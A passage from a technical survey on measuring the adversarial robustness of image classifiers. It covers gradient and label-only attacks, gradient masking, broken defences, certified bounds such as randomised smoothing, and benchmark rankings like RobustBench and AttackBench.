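Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short steps instead. The attacker starts from a random point in the ball around x, then repeatedly takes a step of length α in the direction that raises the loss fastest and projects the result back into the ball. For L-infinity, the step follows the sign of the gradient, and the projection limits the change in each coordinate to at most ε. After a set number of steps, the attacker can restart from another random point and keep the best result.

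Mądry and colleagues tested how much the starting point affects PGD by running it from 100,000 random starts on each of five MNIST images and five CIFAR-10 images. The searches ended at widely separated points, but the final losses for any one image were nearly the same. The researchers conjectured that no other attack based on gradients alone would do much better, but acknowledged that isolated points with a far higher loss could exist.

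A fixed-budget attack shows only whether it succeeded at one budget ε, and the perturbation it finds may go well beyond the boundary, so estimating the distance requires running it again at other budgets. A minimum-norm attack gives one perturbation length per image, which determines its result at every budget. It isn't necessarily weaker at a single budget, either. Pintor and colleagues compared FMN, a minimum-norm attack, with PGD, a fixed-budget attack, on two ImageNet networks at 1,000 queries each, where a query is a pass through the network. On ResNet18, with an L1 budget of 1, FMN succeeded on 38.4% of images and PGD on 31.4%. FMN also succeeded more often in four of the other five comparisons and tied in the fifth.

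### Finding the boundary from labels alone

An attacker who sees only labels can't compute gradients but can still find the boundary by bisection. The attacker takes the original input and any input with another label, checks the label at the midpoint, keeps the half whose ends have different labels, and repeats. Ten queries locate the crossing point to within about a thousandth of the original gap. In the linear example, bisecting between (1, 1) and (0, 1) leads to (0.33, 1), which is 0.67 from the input, although the true L2 distance is 0.40. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) shows that the distance to a flat boundary along a given direction is the true distance divided by the cosine of the angle between that direction and the shortest path. For a CIFAR-10 image, the distance along a random direction is typically about 55 times too long, as with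 random noise, so a good direction matters far more than precise bisection. As *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (2026) explains, Boundary Attack moves along the boundary towards the original input while keeping the label wrong. HopSkipJump samples points around a boundary point to estimate which way the boundary faces, then combines that direction with another bisection.

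### Upper bounds and failed attacks

The length of the perturbation that a successful attack finds is only an upper bound on the distance to the decision boundary, because a shorter perturbation may exist. Different attacks can give very different bounds for the same network. The table shows the median L1 or L2 length of the perturbations that Pintor and colleagues found with four minimum-norm attacks. They tuned each attack separately for every image. BB starts from a misclassified image and follows the boundary, and DDN is a predecessor of FMN that works only in L2.

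| Network | Norm | FAB | BB | DDN | FMN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | L2 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| MNIST, adversarially trained | L2 | 1.36 | 1.34 | 1.71 | 1.23 |
| MNIST, trained with provable bounds | L2 | 2.97 | 1.61 | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| MNIST, trained with provable bounds | L1 | 109.4 | 5.44 | – | 1.96 |

On the CIFAR-10 network, the attacks nearly agree. Judging by the FAB figure for the last network, changing the label of a typical digit takes as much total change as turning 109 pixels from black to white, but FMN did it with the equivalent of two. DDN, however, found shorter L2 perturbations than FMN for the same network. The sensible estimate for an image is the shortest perturbation that any attack has found, so evaluators now run several attacks together.

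Agreement between attacks supports a distance estimate but doesn't prove it accurate. Pintor and colleagues point out that most published attacks are variations on one technique and tend to fail together. The need to save computation also pushes researchers towards loose bounds. *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (2026), for example, uses FGSM to bound the distance to the boundary because its method needs an attack that runs quickly.

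A failed attack gives no bound, because it shows only that one search, with one loss and one set of starting points, did not find a misclassified input. Every other point in the ball remains unchecked. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) explain in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that one working attack is enough to refute a defence, but its developer has to show that no attack can work. Showing this requires a mathematical certificate that covers the whole ball.

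### Gradient masking

Attacks often fail because the gradient provides no useful direction, even though the boundary is close. This is called gradient masking, and it is easy to produce. Multiplying the weights and constant of the linear example by 100 raises the score at (1, 1) to 200. Softmax then assigns the other class a probability of about 10⁻⁸⁷, which rounds to zero in 32-bit floating point. The computed gradient of the cross-entropy loss is also zero, so FGSM and PGD leave the input unchanged, although the boundary is still only 0.40 away.

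Defensive distillation worked in much this way. Its developers trained a network with the logits divided by a constant, used its probabilities as labels for a second network trained the same way, and then removed the division. This left the second network with very large logits. In their tests, the defence cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) shrank the logits again before computing the gradient, made two other small changes to a standard attack, and succeeded on 96.4% of MNIST images. Their later attacks, which used logit differences, succeeded on every image.

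Athalye and colleagues described three ways in which a defence's design can make gradients useless. Some defences include an operation with no usable derivative, such as rounding pixels to a few levels. The attacker can run the real defence forwards but compute the gradient as if the operation left the image unchanged, an approximation that is good enough when the operation changes the image little. Other defences transform the input at random, which makes a single gradient unreliable, so the attacker averages over many random draws. A third group runs the input through a long computation in which gradients vanish or explode, so the attacker rewrites the problem in variables that avoid that computation.

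They also list signs that gradient masking has affected an evaluation: a one-step attack beats an iterative one, an attacker who can see only the outputs beats one who has the whole network, or random sampling finds adversarial examples that a gradient attack misses. It is also a warning sign if a larger perturbation budget doesn't clearly increase the success rate, or if an unlimited budget doesn't bring it to 100%, since an attacker without limits can replace the whole image. A network can show none of these signs and still have masked gradients.

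### The record of overturned defences

Nine papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine learning conference, described their methods as robust to white-box attackers but gave no mathematical guarantee. Athalye and colleagues found that seven of the methods relied on making gradients useless to attackers. They broke six of these completely, reducing accuracy to 0% in four cases and to 5% and 9% in the other two, and broke the seventh partially, reducing its accuracy to 55%. Their attacks stayed within the perturbation limits that each paper had set. One of the two remaining methods, the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The group's claims have since held up fairly well. Its MNIST network had a claimed accuracy of 89.6% at an L-infinity budget of 0.3, and by 2021 the best attacks had reduced it only to 88.0%.

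Researchers responded by testing defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed for the specific defence being tested. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, estimate that the share of defences tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They broke all thirteen recent defences they selected from three leading conferences, in most cases reducing accuracy to that of an undefended network.

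This second round is more troubling than the first, because almost all of the thirteen papers had included an adaptive evaluation. Many reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence, with no analysis of how it should change for the new one. Others maximised a loss that was a poor proxy for misclassification, so even a perfect optimiser could have failed. The successful attacks were consistently simpler than those in the original papers and used only known tools. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, since no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences.

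They chose the thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, not at random, so the result doesn't give a failure rate for defences in general. It does show that peer review and a sincere attempt at an adaptive attack were not enough to catch these errors.

### Evaluation failures in 2025 and 2026

Some recent failures are almost identical to earlier ones. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) examined networks that read marks on voting ballots. The trained networks often gave one answer a probability of exactly 1, and in two of them the limits of floating-point arithmetic reduced the gradients to zero. Standard attacks therefore made the networks look far more robust than they were. On a third network, attack success did not rise steadily with the perturbation budget, which is one of Athalye and colleagues' warning signs. Modifying a loss based on logits solved the problem, much as it had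 for Carlini and Wagner nine years earlier.

Newer defences bring new versions of the problem. Diffusion-based purification runs an image through a generative model to remove any perturbation before classification. *Auto-ART* (2026), a literature review combined with a testing tool, cites Kassis and colleagues, who showed that evaluators had computed gradients through this chain incorrectly and that they can be computed correctly. It also cites Li and colleagues, who found that certain settings of TRADES, a popular form of adversarial training, produce masking. The second finding is more worrying because adversarial training had survived earlier scrutiny better than any other defence.

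*Keep It Real* (2025) tested defences that compress and reconstruct an image before classification. When the researchers replaced one compression model's gradient with random noise, the attack performed about as well as before. The real gradient had evidently been no use to the attacker, so the paper attributes the model's apparent robustness to gradient masking. It also argues that robustness at small perturbation budgets is more likely to be genuine if attacks succeed at large ones. This is weaker evidence, because a poor attack also succeeds more often with a larger budget.

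*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still describes the field as a persistent cycle in which adaptive attacks break each new defence. According to *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), robustness scores remain particularly sensitive to the attack's settings and implementation. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) make a similar criticism of the fixed set of attacks behind the main public ranking. They argue that a high score may come from a strong defence or a weak attack, and that the evaluation provides no way to tell which. They instead compare each attack with the best result from a large pool of attacks. This exposes an attack that is weaker than the others, but can't reveal a weakness in the model that every attack misses.

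## Guaranteed lower bounds on the distance

An attack can show only that the boundary is no further away than the perturbation it found. A certificate works from the other side: it is a proof that the label stays the same everywhere within some distance of the input, the certified radius. The true distance lies between the two:

certified radius ≤ boundary distance ≤ length of the shortest perturbation found

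If the proven lower bound and the upper bound from an attack are close together, they give the distance accurately enough for practical purposes. If they are far apart, the proof may be loose, the attack may be weak, or both. A stronger attack cannot overturn a correct certificate, because the certificate does not depend on any attack. But the certificate guarantees only that the label stays the same within the certified radius, so a network can have a large certified radius around an image it mislabels.

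### Complete verification

A verifier takes a network, an input and a budget ε, and tries to prove that no perturbation within ε changes the label. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) calls a verifier complete if it produces a counterexample whenever one exists. Bisection on ε with a complete verifier would also give the distance from the input to the decision boundary.

This is possible in principle for networks built from ReLUs, units that replace negative numbers with zero and leave positive ones alone. Once every ReLU is fixed as on or off, the network is linear and the problem is easy. But 100 ReLUs have 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, about 10³⁰. Solvers can rule out many combinations at once, but Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that the problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with the network's size. *Is Certifying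 ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) reports that leading verifiers could take up to five minutes per image and settle at most 80% of cases on a small adversarially trained network.

Croce and Hein use a certificate that takes less computation because it considers only the linear region containing the input. The edges of this region are flat, so the distance formula applies to both them and the decision boundary. If the boundary is nearer than every edge, the calculated distance to it is exact. Otherwise the distance to the nearest edge is a valid certificate, because the label can't change within that distance. In the linear example, the input (1, 1) is 0.40 from the boundary, but if the formula held only up to an edge 0.25 away, the certificate would be 0.25. The certificate is therefore useful only if the regions are wide, so Croce and Hein add a term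 to the training loss that widens them.

Many other verifiers are faster but incomplete. One common type works through the network layer by layer, computing the range of values each unit could take if the pixels moved within ε. It certifies the label if the bottom of the winning logit's range is above the top of every other logit's range. The ranges are often too wide because they ignore how units depend on each other. If two units both equal x, and x is between 0 and 1, their difference is always 0, but the ranges alone allow anything from −1 to 1. Such a verifier can therefore fail to certify a robust network, so a missing certificate doesn't show that the network is vulnerable.

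### Dividing the logit gap by its fastest rate of change

The label can't change until the gap between the top two logits has closed. A much faster certificate follows from this:

certified radius = logit gap / largest rate at which the gap can change

A function's Lipschitz constant is the largest rate at which it can change. Dividing the magnitude of a classifier's output at the input by this constant gives a certified radius, which for a linear classifier equals the exact distance to the boundary. For a curved boundary, the constant must bound the slope everywhere the perturbation might reach, not just at the input. In the DeepFool example, F(x) = x₂ − x₁² − 0.1 equals 0.9 at the input (0, 1), and the true distance is about 0.81. For x₁ between −1 and 1, the slope is at most √5 ≈ 2.24, so the certified radius is 0.9/2.24 = 0.40. Restricting x₁ to between −0.6 and 0.6 lowers the maximum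 slope to 1.56 and raises the certified radius to 0.58. This radius is still valid because every point within 0.58 of the input lies in that range.

Multiplying the Lipschitz constants of a deep network's layers gives a quick upper bound on the network's constant L, but the bound can be far too high. Suppose one layer multiplies x₁ by 10 and x₂ by 0.1, and the next multiplies x₁ by 0.1 and x₂ by 10. Each layer has a constant of 10, so the bound is 100, but together they leave the input unchanged, so the true constant is 1. The radius certified using this bound would be a hundredth of the radius certified using the true constant.

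Researchers therefore design networks in which every layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. Many of these networks use orthogonal weight matrices, which preserve the length of a vector, so the product of the layers' constants stays close to the network's true constant. If a perturbation of L2 norm ε changes the logit vector by at most L·ε in L2 norm, the gap between any two logits shrinks by at most √2·L·ε. Dividing the gap between the top two logits by √2·L then gives a certified distance, which takes one pass through the network to compute. Training also has to enlarge this gap, because otherwise the certified distances are correct but close to zero.

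Brau and colleagues compare an ordinary network with a constrained one on a CIFAR-10 image. The ordinary network had a logit gap of 10.2, but its boundary was only about 0.07 away in L2. The constrained network had a certified radius of about 0.24, which corresponds to a logit gap of only 0.34. Attention layers, the main component of transformers, have no limit on how fast their output can change, so standard transformers can't be certified this way.

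The proofs assume exact arithmetic, but programs round numbers. Brau and colleagues describe how Tobler and colleagues exploited errors in one published certifier. The certifier certified a model on 98.42% of MNIST test images at an L2 radius of 1.58, although many adversarial examples lay within that distance. The usual method for estimating a layer's constant introduces another error because it approaches the true value from below. Stopping it early makes L too small and the certified radius too large.

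### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing needs no knowledge of the network's internal structure. It builds a new classifier from the original one, called the base network, by taking a vote over noisy copies of the input. In the version described by Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, certification has five steps:

1. Make many copies of the input and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate.
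2. Run the base network on a small batch of copies and take the most frequent label as the candidate answer.
3. Run it on a much larger, separate batch and count how often that label appears.
4. Use the count to compute p, a lower confidence bound on the probability that the base network gives a noisy copy this label.
5. If p is above 1/2, certify an L2 radius of σΦ⁻¹(p). Otherwise abstain.

Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28 and the radius is 0.64. If p is 0.99 instead, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and the radius is 1.16.

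The certificate works because moving the input by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. If the move is short compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so the vote can't change much. Cohen and colleagues show that the worst possible base classifier has a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. In that case the probability of the winning label falls from p to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ)

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, a perturbation of length 0.5 can reduce the probability to 0.61, which is still a majority, and one of length 0.64 can reduce it to one half. Because the worst case is a flat boundary, the certificate is exact for a linear classifier. In the earlier example at (1, 1), noise with σ = 0.5 leaves the input on its original side with probability 0.79, and the formula gives the true distance of 0.40.

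The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier, but the base network may still have a boundary right next to the input. The guarantee is also statistical, because p is estimated from a finite sample. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies and allowed at most a 0.1% chance of certifying a radius that was too large. With that sample, the certified radius cannot exceed about 3.8σ, even if every copy gets the same label. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) uses 10,000 copies at the same confidence level, which lowers the maximum to about 3.2σ.

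Certifying one ImageNet image took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds. Predicting a class without a certificate took 0.15 seconds, using 100 noisy copies of the image. The classifier abstains when the vote among the copies is too close, so an attacker can make it abstain by pushing the vote towards a tie without leaving the certified radius.

Levine and Feizi remove the statistical uncertainty for L1 and fractional Lp perturbations of digital images. Because pixels take only 256 values, they can choose noise with a small, fixed set of outcomes and average exactly over all of them.

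### Why an L2 certificate is weak under L-infinity

Gaussian smoothing certifies an L2 ball, and the largest L-infinity ball that fits inside an L2 ball of radius R has radius R/√d. An L2 radius of 0.5 on CIFAR-10 therefore guarantees an L-infinity radius of 0.5/√3,072, or about 2.3/255. The usual L-infinity budget of 8/255 requires an L2 radius of 1.74. Even with p = 0.99, that radius requires σ = 0.75, a noise standard deviation equal to three quarters of the range from black to white. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, an L2 radius of 0.5 guarantees an L-infinity radius of about a third of one brightness step (1/255).

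With Gaussian noise, R is the largest L2 radius that the vote probabilities alone can guarantee. Cohen and colleagues prove that for every perturbation longer than R, some base classifier has the same vote probabilities at the original input, but its smoothed classifier does not keep the label at the perturbed input. Any L-infinity ball of radius larger than R/√d has corners more than R from its center in L2 distance, so these probabilities alone cannot guarantee a larger L-infinity radius. The theorem leaves open whether other noise, or more information about the base network, could give a larger guarantee.

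Larger images can tolerate more noise. Averaging each four-by-four block of a 224-pixel image produces a 56-pixel image and divides the standard deviation of the noise by four. So σ and the L2 radius can grow roughly with image width, which would keep the L-infinity guarantee about constant as resolution increases. In practice, the L2 radii have been too small to guarantee robustness at an L-infinity radius of 4/255. Cohen and colleagues certified 12% of ImageNet images at an L2 radius of 3, about half the 6.09 needed.

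The same conversion limits L2 certificates derived from Lipschitz bounds. The reverse conversion is no better, since an L-infinity certificate of 8/255 guarantees an L2 radius of only 0.031.

### Certified accuracy

Certified accuracy at ε is the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least ε. It is a lower bound on the share that the classifier labels correctly under every perturbation within ε, while accuracy under a particular set of attacks is an upper bound on that share.

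*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scales a Lipschitz-constrained network to two billion parameters and reports some of the highest deterministic L2 figures. The table compares these figures with the 2019 smoothing results.

| Source | Guarantee | Dataset | L2 radius ε | Certified accuracy | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Deterministic | CIFAR-10 | 36/255 (0.14) | 81.7% | 92.7% |
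| Hu and colleagues | Deterministic | CIFAR-10 | 108/255 (0.42) | 55.8% | 92.7% |
| Hu and colleagues | Deterministic | ImageNet | 36/255 (0.14) | 41.2% | 57.0% |
| Hu and colleagues | Deterministic | ImageNet | 1 | 22.4% | 41.0% |
| Cohen and colleagues | Statistical | ImageNet | 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| Cohen and colleagues | Statistical | ImageNet | 1 | 37% | 57% |

On CIFAR-10, an L2 radius of 36/255 converts to an L-infinity radius of about 0.65 brightness steps, so the certificates behind the 81.7% figure do not cover an attacker who changes every coordinate by a single step. That figure also depended on extra training images from a generative model. Without them, the best result at this radius was 73.2%.

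At a radius of 1 on ImageNet, smoothing certified more images in 2019 than the deterministic method did in 2026, though with a weaker guarantee and on a sample of only 500 images. Smoothing has since improved, and newer versions use a generative model to remove the added noise before the image reaches the base network. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) trains the base network on adversarial examples suited to this process. On CIFAR-10, it reports gains in certified accuracy of 2.7% at an L2 radius of 0.75 and 3.8% at 1.00, and claims the best results at those radii.

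Training a network for certification still lowers its accuracy on unaltered images. The network that Hu and colleagues trained for a radius of 1 on ImageNet labels only 41% of such images correctly. Mangal and colleagues argue that this loss of accuracy is not inevitable. They cite a proof that, if images of different classes are far enough apart, some function labels them all correctly and has Lipschitz certificates equal to the true boundary distances. But the proof does not show that training can find such a function, and approximating it may take a much larger network.

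### When certified accuracy bounds accuracy under attack

Certified accuracy is computed on unaltered images. Mangal and colleagues prove that it is also a lower bound on accuracy under attack if three conditions hold:

- The attacker starts from inputs drawn from the same distribution and adds perturbations of norm at most ε.
- Any two inputs in that distribution with different true labels are at least 2ε apart.
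- The true label does not change within ε of any input in the distribution.

If the classifier labels an image correctly and has a valid certificate at ε, its label stays the same after any allowed perturbation. By the third condition, the true label also stays the same, so the classifier is still correct. This holds for every image that counts towards certified accuracy, whatever the attacker knows and however they choose the perturbation. Images without certificates may also stay correctly classified, so certified accuracy is only a lower bound on accuracy under attack.

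The last two conditions concern the true labels, so no property of the network can ensure them. Mangal and colleagues cite evidence that standard image datasets satisfy the separation condition, but both conditions become harder to meet as ε grows.

The theorem also refers to the whole distribution, and a test set is only a sample of it. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, gives a margin of about 1.2 percentage points for 10,000 independent images at 95% confidence. A measured certified accuracy of 81.7% would then support a guarantee of about 80.5% accuracy on new images from the same distribution under attacks within the same ε.

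## Robust accuracy, robustness curves and benchmark rankings

Each image has its own boundary distance, so comparing two networks requires a summary of many distances. The usual summary is robust accuracy at ε, the share of test inputs that a network still classifies correctly under the attacks tried within a perturbation budget ε. Plotting this share against ε gives the robustness curve. If the distances were known exactly, the curve would be

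ρ(ε) = the share of test inputs whose boundary distance is greater than ε

An input that the network mislabels without any attack counts as having a distance of zero, so ρ(0) is the network's ordinary accuracy. The curve never rises as ε grows. In practice, evaluators use the lengths of the perturbations that attacks find. These lengths are upper bounds on the distances, so the measured curve lies on or above the true curve. The certified accuracy curve lies on or below the true curve.

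### Curves that cross

Suppose two networks, A and B, each classify the same five images correctly. A's boundary distances are 0.3, 0.6, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.7, and B's are 0.1, 0.4, 0.9, 1.2 and 1.5.

| ε | Robust accuracy of A | Robust accuracy of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 100% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 60% |
| 0.65 | 40% | 60% |
| 0.8 | 0% | 60% |
| 1.3 | 0% | 20% |

B's robust accuracy is 60% at both ε = 0.5 and ε = 0.8, while A's falls from 80% to 0%. The curves cross at ε = 0.6, where A stops being robust on two images at once. A benchmark would rank A first if it tested only at ε = 0.5 and B first if it tested only at ε = 0.8.

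The area under a robustness curve equals the mean boundary distance, because each input adds to the curve's height only up to its own boundary distance. The mean is 0.58 for A and 0.82 for B. B is more robust by this measure, even though it also has the smallest boundary distance of the ten image-network pairs.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

A weak attack can distort a comparison even at a single perturbation budget. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested a CIFAR-10 network whose training emphasised the worst of several random perturbations. Its accuracy was 33% under 20 steps of PGD but 0% under an attack with a different loss.

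AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in 2020, reduces this risk by running four attacks in turn with fixed settings:

- APGD-CE is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size while it maximises the cross-entropy loss.
- APGD-DLR runs the same search with a loss based on a ratio of logit differences.
- FAB is the minimum-norm attack that biases its steps towards the original input.
- Square Attack uses no gradients. It tries random changes to square patches of the image and keeps those that help.

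The ratio in APGD-DLR is the gap between the correct logit and the highest other logit, divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits. If the logits are 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1 and the first class is correct, the ratio is 1.0/1.9, or about 0.53. Multiplying all the logits by 100 leaves the ratio unchanged, so large logits don't flatten this loss as they do cross-entropy. Square Attack helps with other kinds of gradient masking because it needs only the network's outputs.

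An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it. Once an attack succeeds on an image, the later ones are skipped, so fragile networks take fewer queries to test. Across 13 networks that Scionis and colleagues tested under L-infinity, the number of queries ranged from 192 to 6,691. According to *Auto-ART*, when Croce and Hein applied AutoAttack to more than 50 published defences, it gave a lower robust accuracy than originally reported in all but one case, often by more than 10 percentage points.

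RobustBench, the public ranking by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, ranks networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack at the standard budgets. It also records each network's ordinary accuracy, architecture and whether training used extra data. The ranking excludes networks that make random choices, run their own optimisation at test time or have mostly zero gradients, so that a fixed set of attacks gives meaningful results. It covers L2 and L-infinity but not L0 or L1.

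A fixed set of attacks also becomes outdated. *Auto-ART* cites an attack by Guo and colleagues that outperformed AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defences. Guo and colleagues designed it for cases in which one part of the loss has a much larger gradient than the rest and pulls the search in a poor direction.

### The leading scores and what they cost

In July 2026 Bunzel compared the networks in four RobustBench rankings with ordinarily trained networks. The last column of the table shows the average loss of ordinary accuracy, in percentage points, relative to an ordinarily trained network with exactly the same architecture.

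| Ranking | Leader's robust accuracy | Leader's ordinary accuracy | Best ordinary network | Average loss, same architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.5% | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 87.28% | 95.51% | 99.5% | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.0% | 8.5 |

All four leaders use MeanSparse, a 2024 method that modifies a network after adversarial training, and Bunzel found no network in the rankings newer than 2024. Robust networks have come to sacrifice less ordinary accuracy over time. The average ordinary accuracy of the ImageNet networks rose from 62.6% for those published in 2019 to 77.4% for those published in 2024.

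Comparing a robust network with the best ordinary network exaggerates the accuracy lost to adversarial training, because the ordinary network may also have a better architecture. Matching architectures removes this difference, but an ordinary accuracy for the exact architecture was available for only 90 of the 186 networks. Bunzel compared most of the others with a related architecture. The CIFAR-10 L2 leader, for instance, is 0.17 points more accurate than its ordinary counterpart, which is a different and smaller network. Even the exact matches don't isolate the effect of adversarial training, because about a quarter of the robust CIFAR-10 networks in the L-infinity ranking used extra training data, which probably hides some of the loss in accuracy.

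Whether robustness is worth the lost accuracy on unaltered images depends on how often attacks occur. Suppose an ordinary network mislabels every attacked image, attackers stay within the standard budget, and all errors are equally bad. On CIFAR-10 under L-infinity, the leading robust network makes fewer errors than the best ordinary one if attackers alter more than about 7% of the images. On ImageNet the threshold is about 16%. Few applications have that large a share of their images attacked, though errors caused by attackers may do far more harm than accidental ones.

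*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) claims 76.4% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an L-infinity budget of 8/255, which exceeds the leading score. The method takes a network with 74.1% robust accuracy and replaces its final layer with one that assigns each image to the class whose typical features are nearest. It computes those typical features partly from the other images in the same batch. Ordinary accuracy falls from 93.7% to 91.9%.

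There are good reasons to wait for independent tests of Wang's defence. Wang acknowledges that the design obfuscates gradients, and evaluates it with a new protocol that attacks two substitute models and adds Square Attack. Many defences evaluated by their own designers have later failed. Boundary distance is also not well defined for a single image under this defence, because the image's label can depend on the rest of the batch.

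### How close attacks come to the best known result

AttackBench, a benchmark of attacks rather than defences, compares each attack with the best results from a large pool of attacks. For each image, it takes the length of the shortest perturbation that any attack in the pool found. The robustness curve based on these lengths is called the attack frontier, and no single attack in the pool can produce a lower curve.

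An index then measures how much of the possible reduction one attack achieves. Suppose that the frontier for network A consists of the five distances given earlier, with a mean of 0.58 and a maximum of 0.7. If one attack finds perturbations of length 0.4, 0.6, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.7, their mean is 0.62, and the attack's index is

(0.7 − 0.62) / (0.7 − 0.58) ≈ 67%

Scionis and colleagues use this index to build combinations of attacks. Their pool contains seven minimum-norm methods, including FMN, DDN and a minimum-norm version of APGD, plus runs from random starting points and runs aimed at particular wrong labels. Starting with an empty combination, their procedure repeatedly gives more queries to whichever attack raises the average index most per query, until it has allocated 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries. They built the combinations on 17 networks and tested them on 13 others, using 1,000 images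 for each network and norm.

The table shows the number of held-out networks, out of 13, on which the 12,000-query combination did at least as well as AutoAttack. The first comparison uses the index, which covers the whole curve, and the second uses robust accuracy at one standard budget.

| Norm | Budget for CIFAR-10 | Budget for ImageNet | Whole curve | Standard budget only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
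| L1 | 12 | 40 | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 |
| L2 | 0.5 | 3 | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 |
| L-infinity | 8/255 | 4/255 | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 |

The whole-curve comparison favours the new combinations because the frontier comes from the same pool of attacks as they do. AutoAttack also doesn't produce a curve, so the researchers had to run it at about ten budgets and join the results with straight lines. The second comparison is more neutral and shows a large difference only for L2, where the combinations lowered robust accuracy by 1.5 points more than AutoAttack on average. On one ImageNet network, AutoAttack left 20.3% of images correctly classified and the combination left 15.5%. Under L-infinity, AutoAttack was better by 0.2 points on average.

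Two different sets of attacks, one much newer, give nearly the same scores, which is reassuring about the L-infinity rankings, at least for networks trained in the usual way. But every method in the newer set relies on gradients, so Scionis and colleagues warn that the set can't faithfully evaluate networks that mask their gradients. AutoAttack does include one attack that doesn't depend on gradients.

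### Ranking networks by the whole curve

The same idea applies to defences. For each image, Scionis and colleagues take the largest distance that any network in a group achieves under the 12,000-query combination. These distances give the defence frontier, the curve of an imaginary network that matches the group's best network on every image. Their Defense Optimality Index (DOI) is the area under a network's curve divided by the area under this frontier.

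If the distances of A and B are listed in the same image order, the frontier distances are 0.3, 0.6, 0.9, 1.2 and 1.5, with a mean of 0.9. A's DOI is then 0.58/0.9, or 64%, and B's is 0.82/0.9, or 91%. The denominator is the same for every network, so ranking by DOI gives the same order as ranking by mean distance. Adding a stronger network to the group can lower every other network's DOI but can't change their order.

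The curves of real networks can cross much as those of A and B do. On ImageNet under L-infinity, one network had higher robust accuracy than another at the standard budget of 4/255 (54.1% against 45.3%), but their curves crossed at a larger budget and their DOIs were almost equal (75.0% and 74.1%). On CIFAR-10 under L2, one network had higher robust accuracy than another at the standard budget (70.3% against 58.9%) but a slightly lower DOI (59.5% against 60.4%).

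To see how much the choice of ε affects a ranking, the researchers used AutoAttack to rank the networks at ten values of ε. Under L2, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks moved by at least five places over this range. Under L-infinity, all ten ImageNet networks moved by at least two places.

Some of these rank changes reflect small differences in accuracy. At the standard L2 budget, three CIFAR-10 networks score between 70.1% and 70.4%, and seven others lie between 62% and 67%, so a change of a few points can move a network five places. With 1,000 images, the standard error of a score near 60% is about 1.5 points. The researchers observed only one pair of L-infinity curves that crossed beyond the standard budget, so most of the reordering under that norm probably happens at smaller budgets. The two crossings above are better evidence of reordering, because the leads at the standard budget were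 9 and 11 points.

The DOI does not depend on a single choice of ε, but it gives equal weight to every budget up to the point where the defence frontier reaches zero. That range can include perturbations that an attacker could not use, or that would change the correct label. If attackers are limited to 0.5, A is the better choice despite its lower DOI. Scionis and colleagues advise practitioners to consider which part of the curve matters for their use.

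Measured curves can also save testing time. More queries can only lower a network's curve, so if a new network already falls below an established one after 4,000 queries, there is little point in running another 8,000. The researchers rejected one CIFAR-10 network this way. This reasoning holds only if the established network's measured curve is close to its true curve, because a stronger attack could lower that curve too.

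### Networks tested outside the norm they trained against

RobustBench lists each network under the norm for which it was submitted, so its scores don't show what happens when an attacker uses another norm. Scionis and colleagues tested every network under all of these norms. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the standard budgets, measured with the 12,000-query combinations.

| Trained against | L1, 12 | L2, 0.5 | L-infinity, 8/255 |
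|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity (highest L-infinity score) | 9.5% | 70.1% | 67.9% |
| L-infinity (ResNet-18) | 4.4% | 65.3% | 57.4% |
| L2 (ResNet-18) | 43.6% | 77.1% | 44.0% |
| L1 | 51.7% | 62.2% | 35.7% |
| L1, L2 and L-infinity | 40.3% | 58.9% | 36.0% |
| L0 | 0.3% | 7.4% | 0.0% |

The two ResNet-18 networks are the fairest comparison because they come from the same paper and have the same architecture. The one trained against L2 scored 13 points lower under L-infinity than the one trained against L-infinity, but 12 points higher under L2 and 39 points higher under L1. The network trained against L0 had the highest DOI of all 20 networks under L0 and ranked 18th under each of the other norms.

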